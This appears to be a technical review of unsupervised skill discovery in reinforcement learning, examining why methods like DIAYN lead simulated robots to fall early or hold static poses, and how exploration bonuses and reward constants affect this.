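The exception for mountain car works because the agent can end that episode before the time limit only by reaching the goal, so a negative reward per step pushes it towards the goal. In Hopper, the quickest way to end the episode is to fall, so the same incentive ruins the skills. The designer therefore has to know what can end an episode before choosing the constant.

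### Negative rewards despite the baseline term

The second reason assumes that the discriminator beats chance. When it does worse, the baseline term is too small to keep the reward from being negative. With 20 skills, chance is 0.05, so a probability of 0.01 gives a reward of −1.61 per step. An agent that expected this to continue would do better to fall and end the episode.

A perfect discriminator rules this out on average. Suppose q(z|s) equals the true probability p(z|s). By Bayes' rule, the average reward of a skill is then

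E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)] = E[log p(s|z) − log p(s)],

where the average is over the states that skill z visits. The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states that skill visits and the states all the skills visit together, so it cannot be negative.

Even when the average reward is positive, single states can have negative rewards, so an agent can gain by ending an episode before a final run of such states. Suppose there are two skills and two states. Skill A spends 90 per cent of its time in state X and 10 per cent in state Y, and skill B does the reverse. Skill A earns log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, for each step in X and log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, for each step in Y. Its average is 0.37, which is positive, as the formula requires. But if skill A spends the first 900 steps of an episode in X and the last 100 in Y, it earns about 529 in the first part and loses about 161 in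 the second, so it would gain by ending the episode at step 900.

Averaged over all skills, the reward falls short of the mutual information by the discriminator's error, which matters most at the start of training. All the skills behave in much the same way at that point, so mutual information is close to zero and almost any error makes the average reward negative. Suppose an untrained discriminator gives ten of the 20 codes a probability of 0.08 each and the other ten 0.02 each, whatever the state. The average reward is −0.223 per step, so an agent loses 223 over an episode that lasts 1,000 steps but only about 2 if it falls at step 10.

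This period may be short, because a discriminator can quickly learn to predict 0.05 for every code when it has no evidence, which brings the reward up to zero. But the policy may learn to fall before then. Short episodes would then give the skills little time to diverge and the discriminator less to learn from. This is possible under the reward formula, but no published measurement shows how often it happens.

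Continuous codes raise a further difficulty, because here the baseline term differs from one code to the next. The squared-error reward that Park and colleagues give for continuous DIAYN comes with an added constant, and the sign depends on it. Suppose the code z comes from a standard bell curve in two dimensions, as in most of their experiments, and the discriminator's guess μ(s) has a fixed variance of 1. Working out both terms of the discriminability reward gives

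log q(z|s) − log p(z) = ½(‖z‖² − ‖z − μ(s)‖²).

The reward is positive when the guess is closer to the code than the origin is. For the code (1, 0) and the guess (0.5, 0), the reward is 0.375. If the programmer drops everything except the squared distance as an irrelevant constant, the reward becomes −0.125 and can never exceed zero. Even with the full formula, the agent has little reason to keep the episode going for some skills. The code (0.1, 0) can earn at most 0.005 per step, when the discriminator recovers it perfectly, so a small error is enough to make ending the episode early attractive.

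### Why else a skill might end in a fall

A video of a robot falling over doesn't show why it fell. Falling may increase the robot's total reward, as in the calculations above, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

An agent may also end the episode early because a fall is the most recognisable thing it has learned to do. Suppose that with 20 skills and the baseline term in place, the robot can balance, but it balances in the same way under every code. The discriminator then does no better than chance, and 1,000 steps of standing earn nothing. A distinctive forward dive that lasts 50 steps, during which the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 0.9, earns about 144. Each step of the dive has a positive reward, so a longer dive would earn more. Learning to stand in a distinctive way would earn up to twenty times as much as the dive, because the agent could collect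 the reward for 1,000 steps instead of 50.

The agent may also have failed to learn to balance. Even a slight lean ends Hopper's episode, and most policies early in training cannot prevent that lean. With a positive reward, the agent earns more from longer episodes, but it still has to learn how to make them last.

The right fix depends on why the agent falls. If it falls because ending the episode early gives it a higher total reward, adding a constant to the reward should stop this. An agent that falls because it cannot balance needs more training or an easier start, and the constant may do little for it. If the agent falls because the discriminator can recognise the dive, a constant helps by rewarding every extra step, but the agent may then stand the same way under every code. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by recording the discriminator's output in the steps before each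 fall and retraining with a larger constant.

### How well documented is deliberate falling?

The reward formula gives skill-discovery agents an incentive to end episodes early, but there is little direct evidence that they have acted on it. Eysenbach and colleagues explain what an optimal agent would do without the baseline term and do not report training an agent that way. Although some of their Hopper skills fall immediately, the agent learned them with the baseline term, so the falls are weak evidence that ending the episode increased the reward. Their Ant learned a skill that flips it onto its back, but its episode can continue in that position.

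A later experiment penalised flipping over, which suggests that ending the episode early might otherwise have benefited the agent. In *Continual Learning of Control Primitives*, Xu, Verma and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to keep learning without anyone returning it to its starting position. In their Ant experiment, two policies take turns of 200 steps each. The forward policy tries to walk to the centre of the arena, and the reset policy, which has ten skills, then moves the robot somewhere else. The reset policy earns the DIAYN reward during its turn. At the end it also receives the negative of the forward policy's next score, multiplied by a weight, so it gains by leaving the robot where the task is hard. The agent loses 300 points if it flips over, which also ends the episode.

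The main text of the paper by Xu and colleagues does not mention the penalty. One plausible reason for it is that their method assumes reversible environments, in which the robot can always get back to where it was. An Ant stuck on its back would violate this assumption, which they call a strong one for the real world.

The rules of the game suggest another reason. If the reset policy flips the robot, the forward policy loses its turn and scores nothing. Unless the robot flips, the forward policy's score cannot be negative, because each step earns e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the centre, plus points for reaching the goal. The reset policy is therefore better off if the forward policy never gets a turn. Without a penalty, it could collect its skill reward for almost the whole turn and flip the robot at the last moment. A penalty of 300 makes that unattractive, since the distance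 part of the forward policy's reward can add up to at most 200 in a turn.

That is inferred from the rules, and Xu and colleagues do not report an agent that played this way. The penalty also gives the reset policy an incentive to hand over a robot that is about to topple, because if the forward policy then flips the robot, the forward policy loses the 300 points and the reset policy gains them.

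The risk that an agent in skill discovery will flip over to end an episode is well understood, but the behaviour itself has so far been poorly documented. Research on imitation learning has tested the incentive to end episodes early more directly.

### The same problem in imitation learning

Adversarial imitation learning also rewards an agent through a discriminator. The agent learns from recordings of an expert doing a task, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward, including two from versions of GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and one from a related method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning).

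| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Prolong the episode |
| log D, used in GAIL | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | End the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Depends on D |

All three formulas rank individual steps in the same order. They differ in how they compare a step with no step at all.

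Kostrikov and colleagues show a problem with the always-positive formula in an environment with three states. The expert walks from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A second agent walks to the second state, goes back to the first, returns to the second and only then enters the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second and D = 2/3 for the step into the goal, because the looping agent takes the first step twice per episode. The step backwards gets no reward, since the expert never takes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

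AIRL has the opposite bias. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily tell a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is low and the reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly respond by ending the episode early instead of learning to imitate the expert. This is the closest observed parallel to the start of DIAYN training, when the average reward can also be negative. In DIAYN, however, this happens because the discriminator predicts the code poorly, not because it classifies the agent correctly.

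*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two diagnostic tests for this problem. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step has a true reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to continue as long as possible in the first and leave as soon as possible in the second. The agent doesn't have to learn to balance or make its skill identifiable, so a wrong choice suggests that the learned reward has the wrong sign.

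Freire and colleagues trained three published implementations of GAIL on expert demonstrations, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy in EarlyTerm−, so they prolonged episodes whether or not this was right. The third did the reverse, ending episodes early in both environments. A researcher who downloaded one of these implementations could therefore get an agent with either bias, depending on which one they chose.

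A method that learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of behaviours failed in another way. The implementation Freire and colleagues tested compares stretches of behaviour of equal length, and in these environments all such stretches have the same true reward. The comparisons therefore carried no information, so the agent kept its randomly initialised reward function. Some runs reached expert level, and others did no better than chance.

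These results show that an agent will end an episode early when a learned reward has the wrong sign, but not how often this happens to a simulated robot in skill discovery, where the baseline term usually provides some protection.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias by learning a reward for the absorbing state. When an episode ends, they add a transition to this state, which they represent with a marker set to one and every other number set to zero. They train the discriminator on these states from both the expert's data and the agent's, so it can learn whether the expert would end early. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state looks unlike the expert's behaviour and gets a low reward at every later step. The value of ending is then r + γr′/(1 − γ), where r is the reward for the last step and r′ is the learned reward for the absorbing state. With γ = 0.99, r′ is multiplied by 99.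 They found this formula much less stable in practice than letting the learning algorithm build up the value step by step.

The fix mattered for tasks that can be finished quickly. In two tests with a simulated robot arm, the agent had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour from 600 human demonstrations, whereas the corrected method learned quickly.

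Copying this remedy into skill discovery would be risky. Suppose only one of 20 skills ends its episodes early. The absorbing state would appear only under that skill's code, so the discriminator would soon identify the code with near certainty. After falling over, the skill would then earn a reward of almost 3.00 for every remaining step without moving. DIAYN avoids this by fixing the value after a fall at zero.

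### Adding a constant

The simplest remedy is to add a positive constant to the reward at every step. Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) do this in all their skill discovery and imitation learning experiments with *BRAXLINES*, their toolkit for both kinds of method. They describe the constant as equivalent to a survival bonus and say it keeps rewards "almost always positive".

The word "almost" is necessary because log q has no lower limit, so no finite constant can keep the reward positive in every case. DIAYN's baseline term is one such constant, and it keeps the reward positive down to a probability of 1/N. A total constant of 4.61 would do so down to a probability of 0.01, and 9.21 down to 0.0001. Probabilities that low should become rare once the discriminator has had some training.

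Gu and colleagues report what they believe to be the first successful DIAYN results on Humanoid, a robot that falls easily and whose episodes end when it falls. The survival bonus may have helped, but they also used a different learning algorithm, stabilised the discriminator with a technique called spectral normalisation, and gave it only the robot's horizontal velocity as input. In their ablations, they removed one ingredient at a time, including spectral normalisation but not the survival bonus, so how much the bonus contributed is unknown.

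Adding a large constant to the reward at every step can stop an agent from falling on purpose, but it can also make standing still more attractive. Suppose a robot has a skill that earns 2.99 per step and is far from the time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future reward is worth about 299, all of which it loses if it falls. Adding 5 to every step raises that loss to about 799 but leaves the reward for making the skill recognisable unchanged, so the agent has more reason to avoid any movement that might topple the robot. An agent learning to walk falls often, and it can avoid that risk by holding a stable pose.

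The bonus does not make an agent prefer walking to a safe pose. When Gu and colleagues used the bonus and gave the discriminator Ant's full state, the robot learned only to pose in slightly different ways.

### Removing the termination rule

The designer can also make every episode the same length. For example, if episodes always last 1,000 steps, a robot that falls at step 10 spends the other 990 on the floor instead of ending the episode. When every episode lasts T steps, adding a constant c to each reward raises the discounted total by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does. The sign of the reward therefore makes no difference, and DIAYN trains the same way with or without its baseline term.

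Removing the termination condition prevents the agent from ending episodes early, but it also removes the pressure to stay upright. A robot on the floor can still earn the full discriminability reward by lying in different positions, so it has no reason to learn to stand. A small penalty for falling, like the one Achiam and colleagues used, restores some of the pressure but builds the designer's preference into the reward.

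Laskin and colleagues tried to measure how much the termination rule had helped DIAYN. They trained three kinds of agent on Gym's Hopper and on the fixed-length DeepMind Control version. The first used DIAYN, and the second used ICM (the intrinsic curiosity module), which rewards an agent for reaching situations that its own model of the environment predicts badly. The third, called Fixed, received only a reward of 1 at every step. The researchers scored all three with the benchmark's own reward, which they treated as a loose indicator of how diverse the agents' behaviour was.

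In Gym, the Fixed agent scored highest, at about 1,000, and DIAYN came second, ahead of ICM. The Fixed agent learned to stand and balance. Its reward of 1 per step matches the survival bonus in Gym's benchmark, which alone adds up to about 1,000 over a full episode.

An experiment in imitation learning gives independent support. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with the always-positive GAIL reward and a discriminator they left untrained. The discriminator returned 0.5 for every step, so the agent received a constant reward of 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. It too scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

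Together, these two results are strong evidence that an agent can get a respectable score on Gym's Hopper without diverse skills or a useful discriminator. DIAYN's reward is mostly positive once its discriminator beats chance, so it includes its own survival bonus. When DIAYN beats a curiosity method on this benchmark, that bonus may be the only reason.

In the DeepMind Control version, the Fixed agent and DIAYN both scored near zero, while ICM scored higher. The Fixed agent was bound to fail because, when every episode has the same length, a constant reward gives every policy the same total and the agent has nothing to learn from. Of the two low scores, only DIAYN's is informative, and it is consistent with DIAYN having relied on the termination rule to keep Hopper upright.

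The low scores in DeepMind Control weaken the comparison, however. Laskin and colleagues divided each score by the best that any of the three agents achieved in the same environment. That best score was 1,000 in Gym but only 3 in DeepMind Control, where a perfect agent scores 1,000. ICM therefore earned 0.3 per cent of the available reward there, at most three points more than DIAYN, and all three agents failed at the task by any ordinary standard. Laskin and colleagues conclude that ICM learned diverse behaviour in both environments, but a score of 3 is weak evidence for that, and they do not say how many runs it is based on.

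The two versions of Hopper come from different suites and differ in their reward functions as well as their termination rules. Gym's reward function directly rewards survival, while DeepMind Control's does not, so an agent could behave identically in both and get very different scores. A cleaner test would be to train DIAYN on Gym's Hopper with and without the termination rule, and compare how the robots move as well as their scores.

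## What have experiments found about the skills agents learn?

An agent can earn the discriminability reward by running or by holding a pose, so only experiments can show which it learns. Eysenbach and colleagues describe robots that hop, flip and run, but several later groups found that the same method left robots standing still. These results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Some of the evidence also relies on judgements made by watching videos.

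### DIAYN's first inventory

Eysenbach and colleagues trained DIAYN on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, then scored each finished skill with the benchmark's own reward.

| Body | What the skills do | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Hop or stand for the whole episode | At least 1,000 |
| Hopper | Hop forwards aggressively or dive backwards | 100 to 1,000 |
| Hopper | Fall over immediately | Below 100 |
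| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Well above −100 |
| HalfCheetah | Run in place, flop onto the nose or do backflips | About −100 |
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards quickly | Well below −100 |
| Ant | Move in curves, rotate in place or flip onto the back | None above about 1,000 |

For comparison, the paper cites scores of 1,000 to 3,000 on Hopper, 1,000 to 5,000 on HalfCheetah and 700 to 2,000 on Ant for standard algorithms trained directly on the task. The best Hopper skills therefore reach at least the bottom of the Hopper range. But the survival bonus alone gives about 1,000 for a full episode, so the highest-scoring skills include some that travel and some that only balance.

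There is little evidence that the agents fell immediately because they needed more incentive to survive. In their Humanoid experiments, Park and colleagues tried adding 0, 0.03 or 0.3 to the reward at each step for staying alive, and the choice made no significant difference to performance.

HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, and its benchmark reward penalizes effort. Untrained skills score close to zero, while DIAYN's skills rarely did. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that every skill takes actions to make itself distinguishable. But a robot can exert effort without travelling. Running in place scores about −100, and straining to hold an awkward posture would also lose points. Scores far above or below −100 are better evidence of movement because they require sustained running in one direction.

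The Ant results are the hardest to interpret. A robot that does nothing scores about 1,000, and no learned skill did better. Eysenbach and colleagues explain that most of the skills move in arcs, which earns little from a reward for running straight ahead. The score can't confirm this, since a robot holding a tense pose would also score below 1,000. A separate test, which scored the skills by their distance from the starting point, provides better evidence. Some DIAYN skills did well on it, while a single policy trained with an exploration bonus did poorly. But this test concerns the best skills in each set, so a set of mostly stationary skills could pass if a few of them walked.

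### Distance between the first state and the last

Park and colleagues instead measured the average distance between the states at the start and end of an episode. They first rescaled each number in the state by its mean and standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random behaviour, so that no single quantity would dominate the distance. They repeated the experiment eight times. On both Ant and HalfCheetah, the average distance was smaller under DIAYN and DADS than under a random policy.

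A random policy should be easy to beat, because it makes the robot twitch, drifting and changing posture only by accident. If the trained agents had merely failed to learn locomotion, they might have done about as well. They did worse, which suggests that training had removed some of the accidental movement.

The measure would miss the movement of a robot that walks in a full circle, because the robot finishes where it began. This could matter because the original DIAYN paper describes an Ant that moves in arcs. But Park and colleagues also plotted their Ant agents' routes across the floor, and DIAYN and DADS produced no real locomotion, even when the researchers increased the code from two dimensions to five. Gu and colleagues' Ant had also posed instead of travelling.

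It remains unclear why the original Ant walked and the later ones held static poses, because the experiments differ in several ways. Eysenbach and colleagues used discrete codes and episodes of up to 1,000 steps, while the later Ant whose routes were plotted had continuous codes and episodes of 200 steps. Eysenbach and colleagues also looked at the best skills in a set, while the group that plotted the routes looked at the average. Both reports could be accurate if a DIAYN agent learns a few moving skills and many stationary ones. Measuring the displacement of every skill in the original setup would test this.

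The evaluation method can also affect how much a skill appears to move. *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere* (2023) plotted the routes of a DIAYN agent after 5 million steps in an environment without walls, with the random part of its actions switched off, and found that it "cannot move at all in any direction". The paper's heatmaps of visited positions gave a different impression of DIAYN, although the two kinds of plot nearly agreed for the other methods. The difference is probably due to random actions moving the agent around. DIAYN rewards such randomness, so an evaluation that leaves it on can credit a skill with movement that its code does not control.

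### More training, fewer hurdles

Park and colleagues next tested whether the skills were useful for clearing hurdles. They trained DIAYN and DADS on HalfCheetah with eight discrete codes, froze the resulting skills, and trained a higher-level controller to choose a new skill every 25 steps. The robot earned one point for each hurdle it jumped. For both methods, skills trained for 2 million episodes scored lower than skills trained for 500,000.

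The hurdle score fell after four times as much training, which suggests that DIAYN's objective itself favours poses. If static skills were only an early stage before the agent learned to run, the extra practice should have raised the score or at least left it unchanged. Early in training, a skill may still move the robot along because the agent has not yet brought it under control. Further training makes the skill more predictable, which helps the discriminator but leaves the controller with less movement to work with. Park and colleagues give essentially this explanation.

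Long training can also damage a policy for reasons unrelated to its objective, such as unstable networks. LSD, the researchers' own method, serves as a partial control. Its hurdle score rose over the same period with the same learning algorithm and network size, so long training did not damage every agent. However, the settings were not identical. On HalfCheetah, LSD used a fixed randomness weight of 0.01, while DIAYN and DADS adjusted theirs automatically. The researchers also describe the decline only for hurdles, not for two other tasks in which an Ant had to turn or flip to a target orientation.

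The decline is consistent with DIAYN's earlier success on hurdles, because pretrained skills can be better than none and still get worse with further training. Eysenbach and colleagues found that a controller choosing among DIAYN skills beat three methods that learned the hurdles task without pretrained skills.

### The "yoga poses"

*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) reports static skills that resemble yoga poses, learned by the paper's own method, which has no discriminator. Laskin and colleagues, however, cite the paper as having found that DIAYN learns such skills.

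Zahavy and colleagues' method builds a set of policies one at a time. Each round, it finds the reward function on which the best policy in the set does as badly as possible, then trains a new policy for that reward and adds it to the set. Each reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the robot's observation, which describe its body's positions and velocities. On Cheetah, Hopper and Walker in the DeepMind Control suite, the researchers found a mixture of locomotion, postures and what they labelled "yoga poses".

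Static postures are unsurprising under such a reward. If most of the weight falls on a joint's position, the agent does best to push that joint as far as it will go and hold it there. Frozen poses can therefore arise without a mutual information objective, and a video of one is not enough to identify the objective that produced it.

*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same group, also reports that Walker learns static, yoga-like behaviour without a task reward, unless a reward that explicitly pushes policies apart is added. The Walker policies shown for this setting were trained with the worst-case reward from the earlier paper, so this is again weak evidence about DIAYN. The researchers assessed diversity only by looking at the behaviour, and trained eight policies in sequence instead of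 repeating each experiment with several random seeds.

The same paper also tests a reward closely related to DIAYN's. The researchers required each Walker policy to keep at least 90 per cent of the best score for standing, and used various rewards to make the policies differ. The discriminability reward produced some variety, but less than the rewards designed to push policies apart. Zahavy and colleagues suspect that the policies were already easy to tell apart, so changing them would have earned little extra reward. The ceiling on mutual information would predict this, although here too the comparison is based on how the policies look.

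They also prove that the discriminability objective is convex in the share of time a skill spends in each state, when the other skills stay fixed. Maximising a convex function can leave training at a local peak, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists. They do not claim that convexity causes poor diversity in practice.

Laskin and colleagues saw frozen poses with DIAYN on Walker and on Quadruped, a four-legged body in the DeepMind Control suite. They say that all the DIAYN skills they visualised became stuck, but acknowledge that this is hard to see in still images. They do not report how far the agent moved under these skills.

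They also trained every method with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning algorithm that adds noise to the agent's actions but does not reward the agent for randomness. Their version of DIAYN therefore lacked the randomness bonus that Eysenbach and colleagues had included to push skills apart. Its absence may have made poses more likely, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the Ant that Park and colleagues trained posed despite the bonus.

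### Scores after fine-tuning

A frozen pose might still be a good starting point for learning something else. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the best-scoring skill on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On all three, the agent learned faster than one that started from scratch, averaged over five random seeds and not counting the steps spent on pretraining.

Laskin and colleagues ran a larger test on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has twelve tasks for three bodies: Walker, Quadruped and Jaco, a robotic arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. The DIAYN agents practised for 2 million steps, then had 100,000 steps with the task reward, and spent the first 4,000 of those choosing a skill. The other agents had only the 100,000 steps. The "expert" score in the table comes from an agent that trained on the task for 2 million steps. Each score is an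 average over ten seeds.

| Body and task | From scratch | After DIAYN | Change | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: flip | 538 | 319 | −41% | 799 |
| Walker: run | 325 | 158 | −51% | 796 |
| Walker: stand | 899 | 695 | −23% | 984 |
| Walker: walk | 748 | 498 | −33% | 971 |
| Quadruped: jump | 236 | 660 | +180% | 888 |
| Quadruped: run | 157 | 433 | +176% | 888 |
| Quadruped: stand | 392 | 851 | +117% | 920 |
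| Quadruped: walk | 229 | 576 | +152% | 866 |
| Jaco: reach bottom left | 72 | 39 | −46% | 193 |
| Jaco: reach bottom right | 117 | 38 | −68% | 203 |
| Jaco: reach top left | 116 | 19 | −84% | 191 |
| Jaco: reach top right | 94 | 28 | −70% | 223 |

Compared with training from scratch, 2 million steps of practice with DIAYN helped on every Quadruped task and hurt on all the others. As a fraction of the expert's score, the average over the benchmark's twelve tasks was slightly lower after DIAYN (0.44) than from scratch (0.49).

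Laskin and colleagues do not explain why the effect depends on the body. Quadruped may have more room to improve. An agent that starts from scratch gets only 18 to 43 per cent of the expert's score on the Quadruped tasks, but 91 per cent on Walker's standing task. If Quadruped is slow to learn to stand, a pretrained upright posture saves it a lot of time. That would explain the standing score of 851, 92 per cent of the expert's. The posture would also help with walking, because a robot has to be upright before it can walk.

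Room for improvement does not fully explain these results. An agent trained from scratch reaches only 41 per cent of the expert's score on Walker's running task and 43 per cent on Quadruped's standing task, yet pretraining halved the Walker score and more than doubled the Quadruped one. The type of pose may matter. Walker has two legs and falls easily, so many of the postures it can hold without effort are probably on the ground, whereas the four-legged Quadruped can rest in a stable stance that is already useful. This would also explain why a method known for static skills made Walker worse at standing.

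The Jaco arm has to reach a particular place. A policy that has learned to keep the arm motionless must first unlearn this, and it collects little experience near the target in the meantime. An agent that starts from scratch doesn't have this problem. That could explain why DIAYN did the most damage on Jaco, but the benchmark scores alone cannot confirm it.

Diverse skills may not explain DIAYN's gains on Quadruped, because a method that learns no skills scored about as well. Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly. On Quadruped it scored 637 for jumping, 459 for running, 766 for standing and 536 for walking, all close to DIAYN's scores. The gains may instead come from practice controlling a difficult body, though not every kind of practice helped. The curiosity method ICM scored below the agent trained from scratch on every Quadruped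 task.

The task rewards may also favour a still robot. Locomotion rewards commonly combine posture with speed, so a robot that stands upright without moving can collect part of the score. Laskin and colleagues saw frozen poses on both Walker and Quadruped, but DIAYN pretraining hurt performance on Walker and improved it on Quadruped. Scoring a motionless, upright robot on each task would show how much of the Quadruped gain requires movement. Without that check, a high score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the pretrained skills involved movement.

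### Recent reruns

Researchers still use DIAYN as a baseline, but not all of their tests are relevant to static skills. Kayal and colleagues' MiniGrid experiments are not, because a grid agent has no posture to hold. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared DIAYN with other methods on a simulated humanoid with 69 controllable degrees of freedom. The paper's imitation test measures how closely the humanoid reproduces recorded human motions, so a poor score could mean either that the humanoid froze or that it moved in the wrong way.

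Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints, to follow 100 codes. Three of their agents used a single discriminator, as DIAYN does, and differed only in what it could observe. A fourth used three discriminators, each given its own part of the observation.

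To measure state coverage, the researchers ran every skill for 20 seconds and recorded the robot's linear velocity, its angular velocity and the direction of gravity relative to its body. They divided the range of each quantity into 50 bins and calculated the average share of bins that the skills reached.

| What the discriminator observes | State coverage |
|---|---|
| Linear and angular velocity | 42.9% |
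| The same, plus the direction of gravity | 49.6% |
| The same, plus joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| All of these, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The agent whose single discriminator received all the inputs had the fastest-rising reward and the lowest coverage. Cui and colleagues report that most of its skills stood still in different poses. Too little training does not easily explain this, because the agent was doing well by its own reward. The result also fits the explanation that poses are the easiest way to make skills recognisable, because once the discriminator received information about the joints, it could identify the robot's code without the robot moving.

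The coverage figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. They leave out joint angles, so a hundred different crouches would add little to a robot's coverage, while the second agent was rewarded for varying the same quantities that the measure includes. One would still expect a stationary robot to have low velocity coverage, but Cui and colleagues do not report how many skills stood still or how many times they repeated the training.

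Their reward also penalised vertical movement, rolling and pitching, torque, and sudden changes in the robot's actions, all of which makes stillness more attractive. With the weights they list, moving up or down at 0.3 metres per second reduces the reward by 0.18 per step. That is small beside the maximum discriminability reward of log 100, or 4.61, but if a pose and a gait are equally recognisable, even a small penalty favours the pose. All four agents faced the same penalties, so the penalties alone cannot explain the difference in coverage. An agent that can signal only with its velocity has to accept the penalties for moving, whereas one that can signal with its joints can avoid most of them by standing still.

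## Does making agents explore more prevent static skills?

Rewarding exploration can stop a robot from holding static poses, but on its own it tends to produce skills with similar movements. Some methods correct a bias in the discriminability reward that discourages agents from visiting new states. Others directly reward the agent for visiting a wide range of states, but these also need a way to keep the skills distinct.

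### Why new states pay badly

When Gregor and colleagues introduced VIC, they noted that an agent earns little reward in a new state, even if the state would suit one of its skills perfectly, because the discriminator has not yet learned to identify skills there.

In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) calculate the size of this penalty for N equally likely skills. A state that only one skill visits earns the maximum reward, log N. For a state that no skill has visited, they assume the discriminator gives each skill probability 1/N, so the reward is log(1/N) + log N, which is zero. They find the same gap for rewards like that of DADS, which compare how often one skill visits a state with how often all the skills together visit it.

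A real discriminator may favour some skills over others in states the agent has never visited. In the mazes that Campos and colleagues used, a trained discriminator's division of the floor among skills extended into areas the agent had never reached, so a skill might earn as high a reward there as in familiar areas. The agent would then have no reason to seek out or avoid the new areas. If the discriminator confidently assigns a new state to the wrong skill, the reward is negative and the agent is better off staying away.

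### A bonus for disagreement

A discriminator can be unsure about a state because several skills visit it, or because the discriminator has been trained on too little data there. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out that the discriminability reward treats the two cases alike. The policy has to change if skills overlap, but if data is lacking, the agent only has to go back and collect more.

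Their method, DISDAIN, trains M discriminators from different random starting points and adds a bonus for disagreement among them:

bonus = H[(1/M) Σ qᵢ(z|s)] − (1/M) Σ H[qᵢ(z|s)].

The bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose there are two codes and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator gives the codes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for each code, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the bonus is 0.37 nats. In a familiar state that both skills visit equally often, both discriminators learn to predict 0.5 for each code, so the bonus is zero. The discriminability reward uses the average prediction, so it is zero in both states.

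Strouse and colleagues tested the DISDAIN exploration bonus on Four Rooms, a grid of 104 cells. The agent had 128 codes and 20 steps per episode, enough to reach any of 103 cells, and the discriminators received only the cell where each skill ended. Without a bonus, agents never learned more than the equivalent of 30 fully distinct skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. A much simpler bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times a skill has ended in a given cell, worked about as well.

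Counting visits is impractical in Atari games, where the state is an image. Across 57 games, DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills, but random network distillation, a general-purpose exploration bonus, did not help at any weight. Strouse and colleagues suggest that general-purpose bonuses work better with fixed task rewards than with a reward that changes as the discriminator learns.

These results are good evidence that the discriminator's lack of training on new states holds agents back, but they don't show that correcting for it prevents static skills. In Four Rooms the codes outnumber the reachable cells, so the agent can increase its reward only by ending in more places. With four codes, it could earn the maximum in four neighbouring cells. The bonus would draw it elsewhere until the discriminators' predictions agreed across the whole grid, and then the four neighbouring cells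 would again earn as much as any others. A robot could likewise make its skills distinguishable by holding a different pose for each code. In the quadruped experiment by Cui and colleagues, the agent that mostly posed also had the fastest-rising reward, so a more accurate estimate of the reward in new states would probably have given it little incentive to move.

### Explore first, assign codes afterwards

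Campos and colleagues propose a method called EDL that separates exploration from skill learning. It has three stages.

1. Collect a fixed set of states that covers the environment.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a code and reconstructs the state from it. This divides the collected states among the codes.
3. Train the policy to reach the states that belong to its code, with the reward log q(s|z), where q(s|z) is the autoencoder's estimate of how likely state s is under code z.

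The agent can't make its task easier by staying near the start, because the target states are fixed before the policy starts learning. Campos and colleagues model q(s|z) as a bell curve, so the reward falls with the squared distance from the centre of the code's region. An agent that has moved just far enough to be recognisable still earns more reward by moving closer to the centre.

"Explore, Discover and Learn" tests its method, EDL, on a point that moves through two-dimensional mazes, with ten skills and 50 steps per episode. In a maze with narrow passages, EDL's skills spread across the maze, while skills trained with two versions of the usual mutual information reward mostly stayed in the first room and reached no further than an untrained policy.

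However, EDL's exploration stage failed in that maze. Campos and colleagues used state marginal matching, which trains a policy to visit states evenly. It worked in a simpler maze but could not get through the narrow passages in this one, so they sampled states directly from the maze instead. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to cover states it did not find itself. The reward also relied on straight-line distance, which ignores walls, so the agent needed a further technique to avoid getting stuck.

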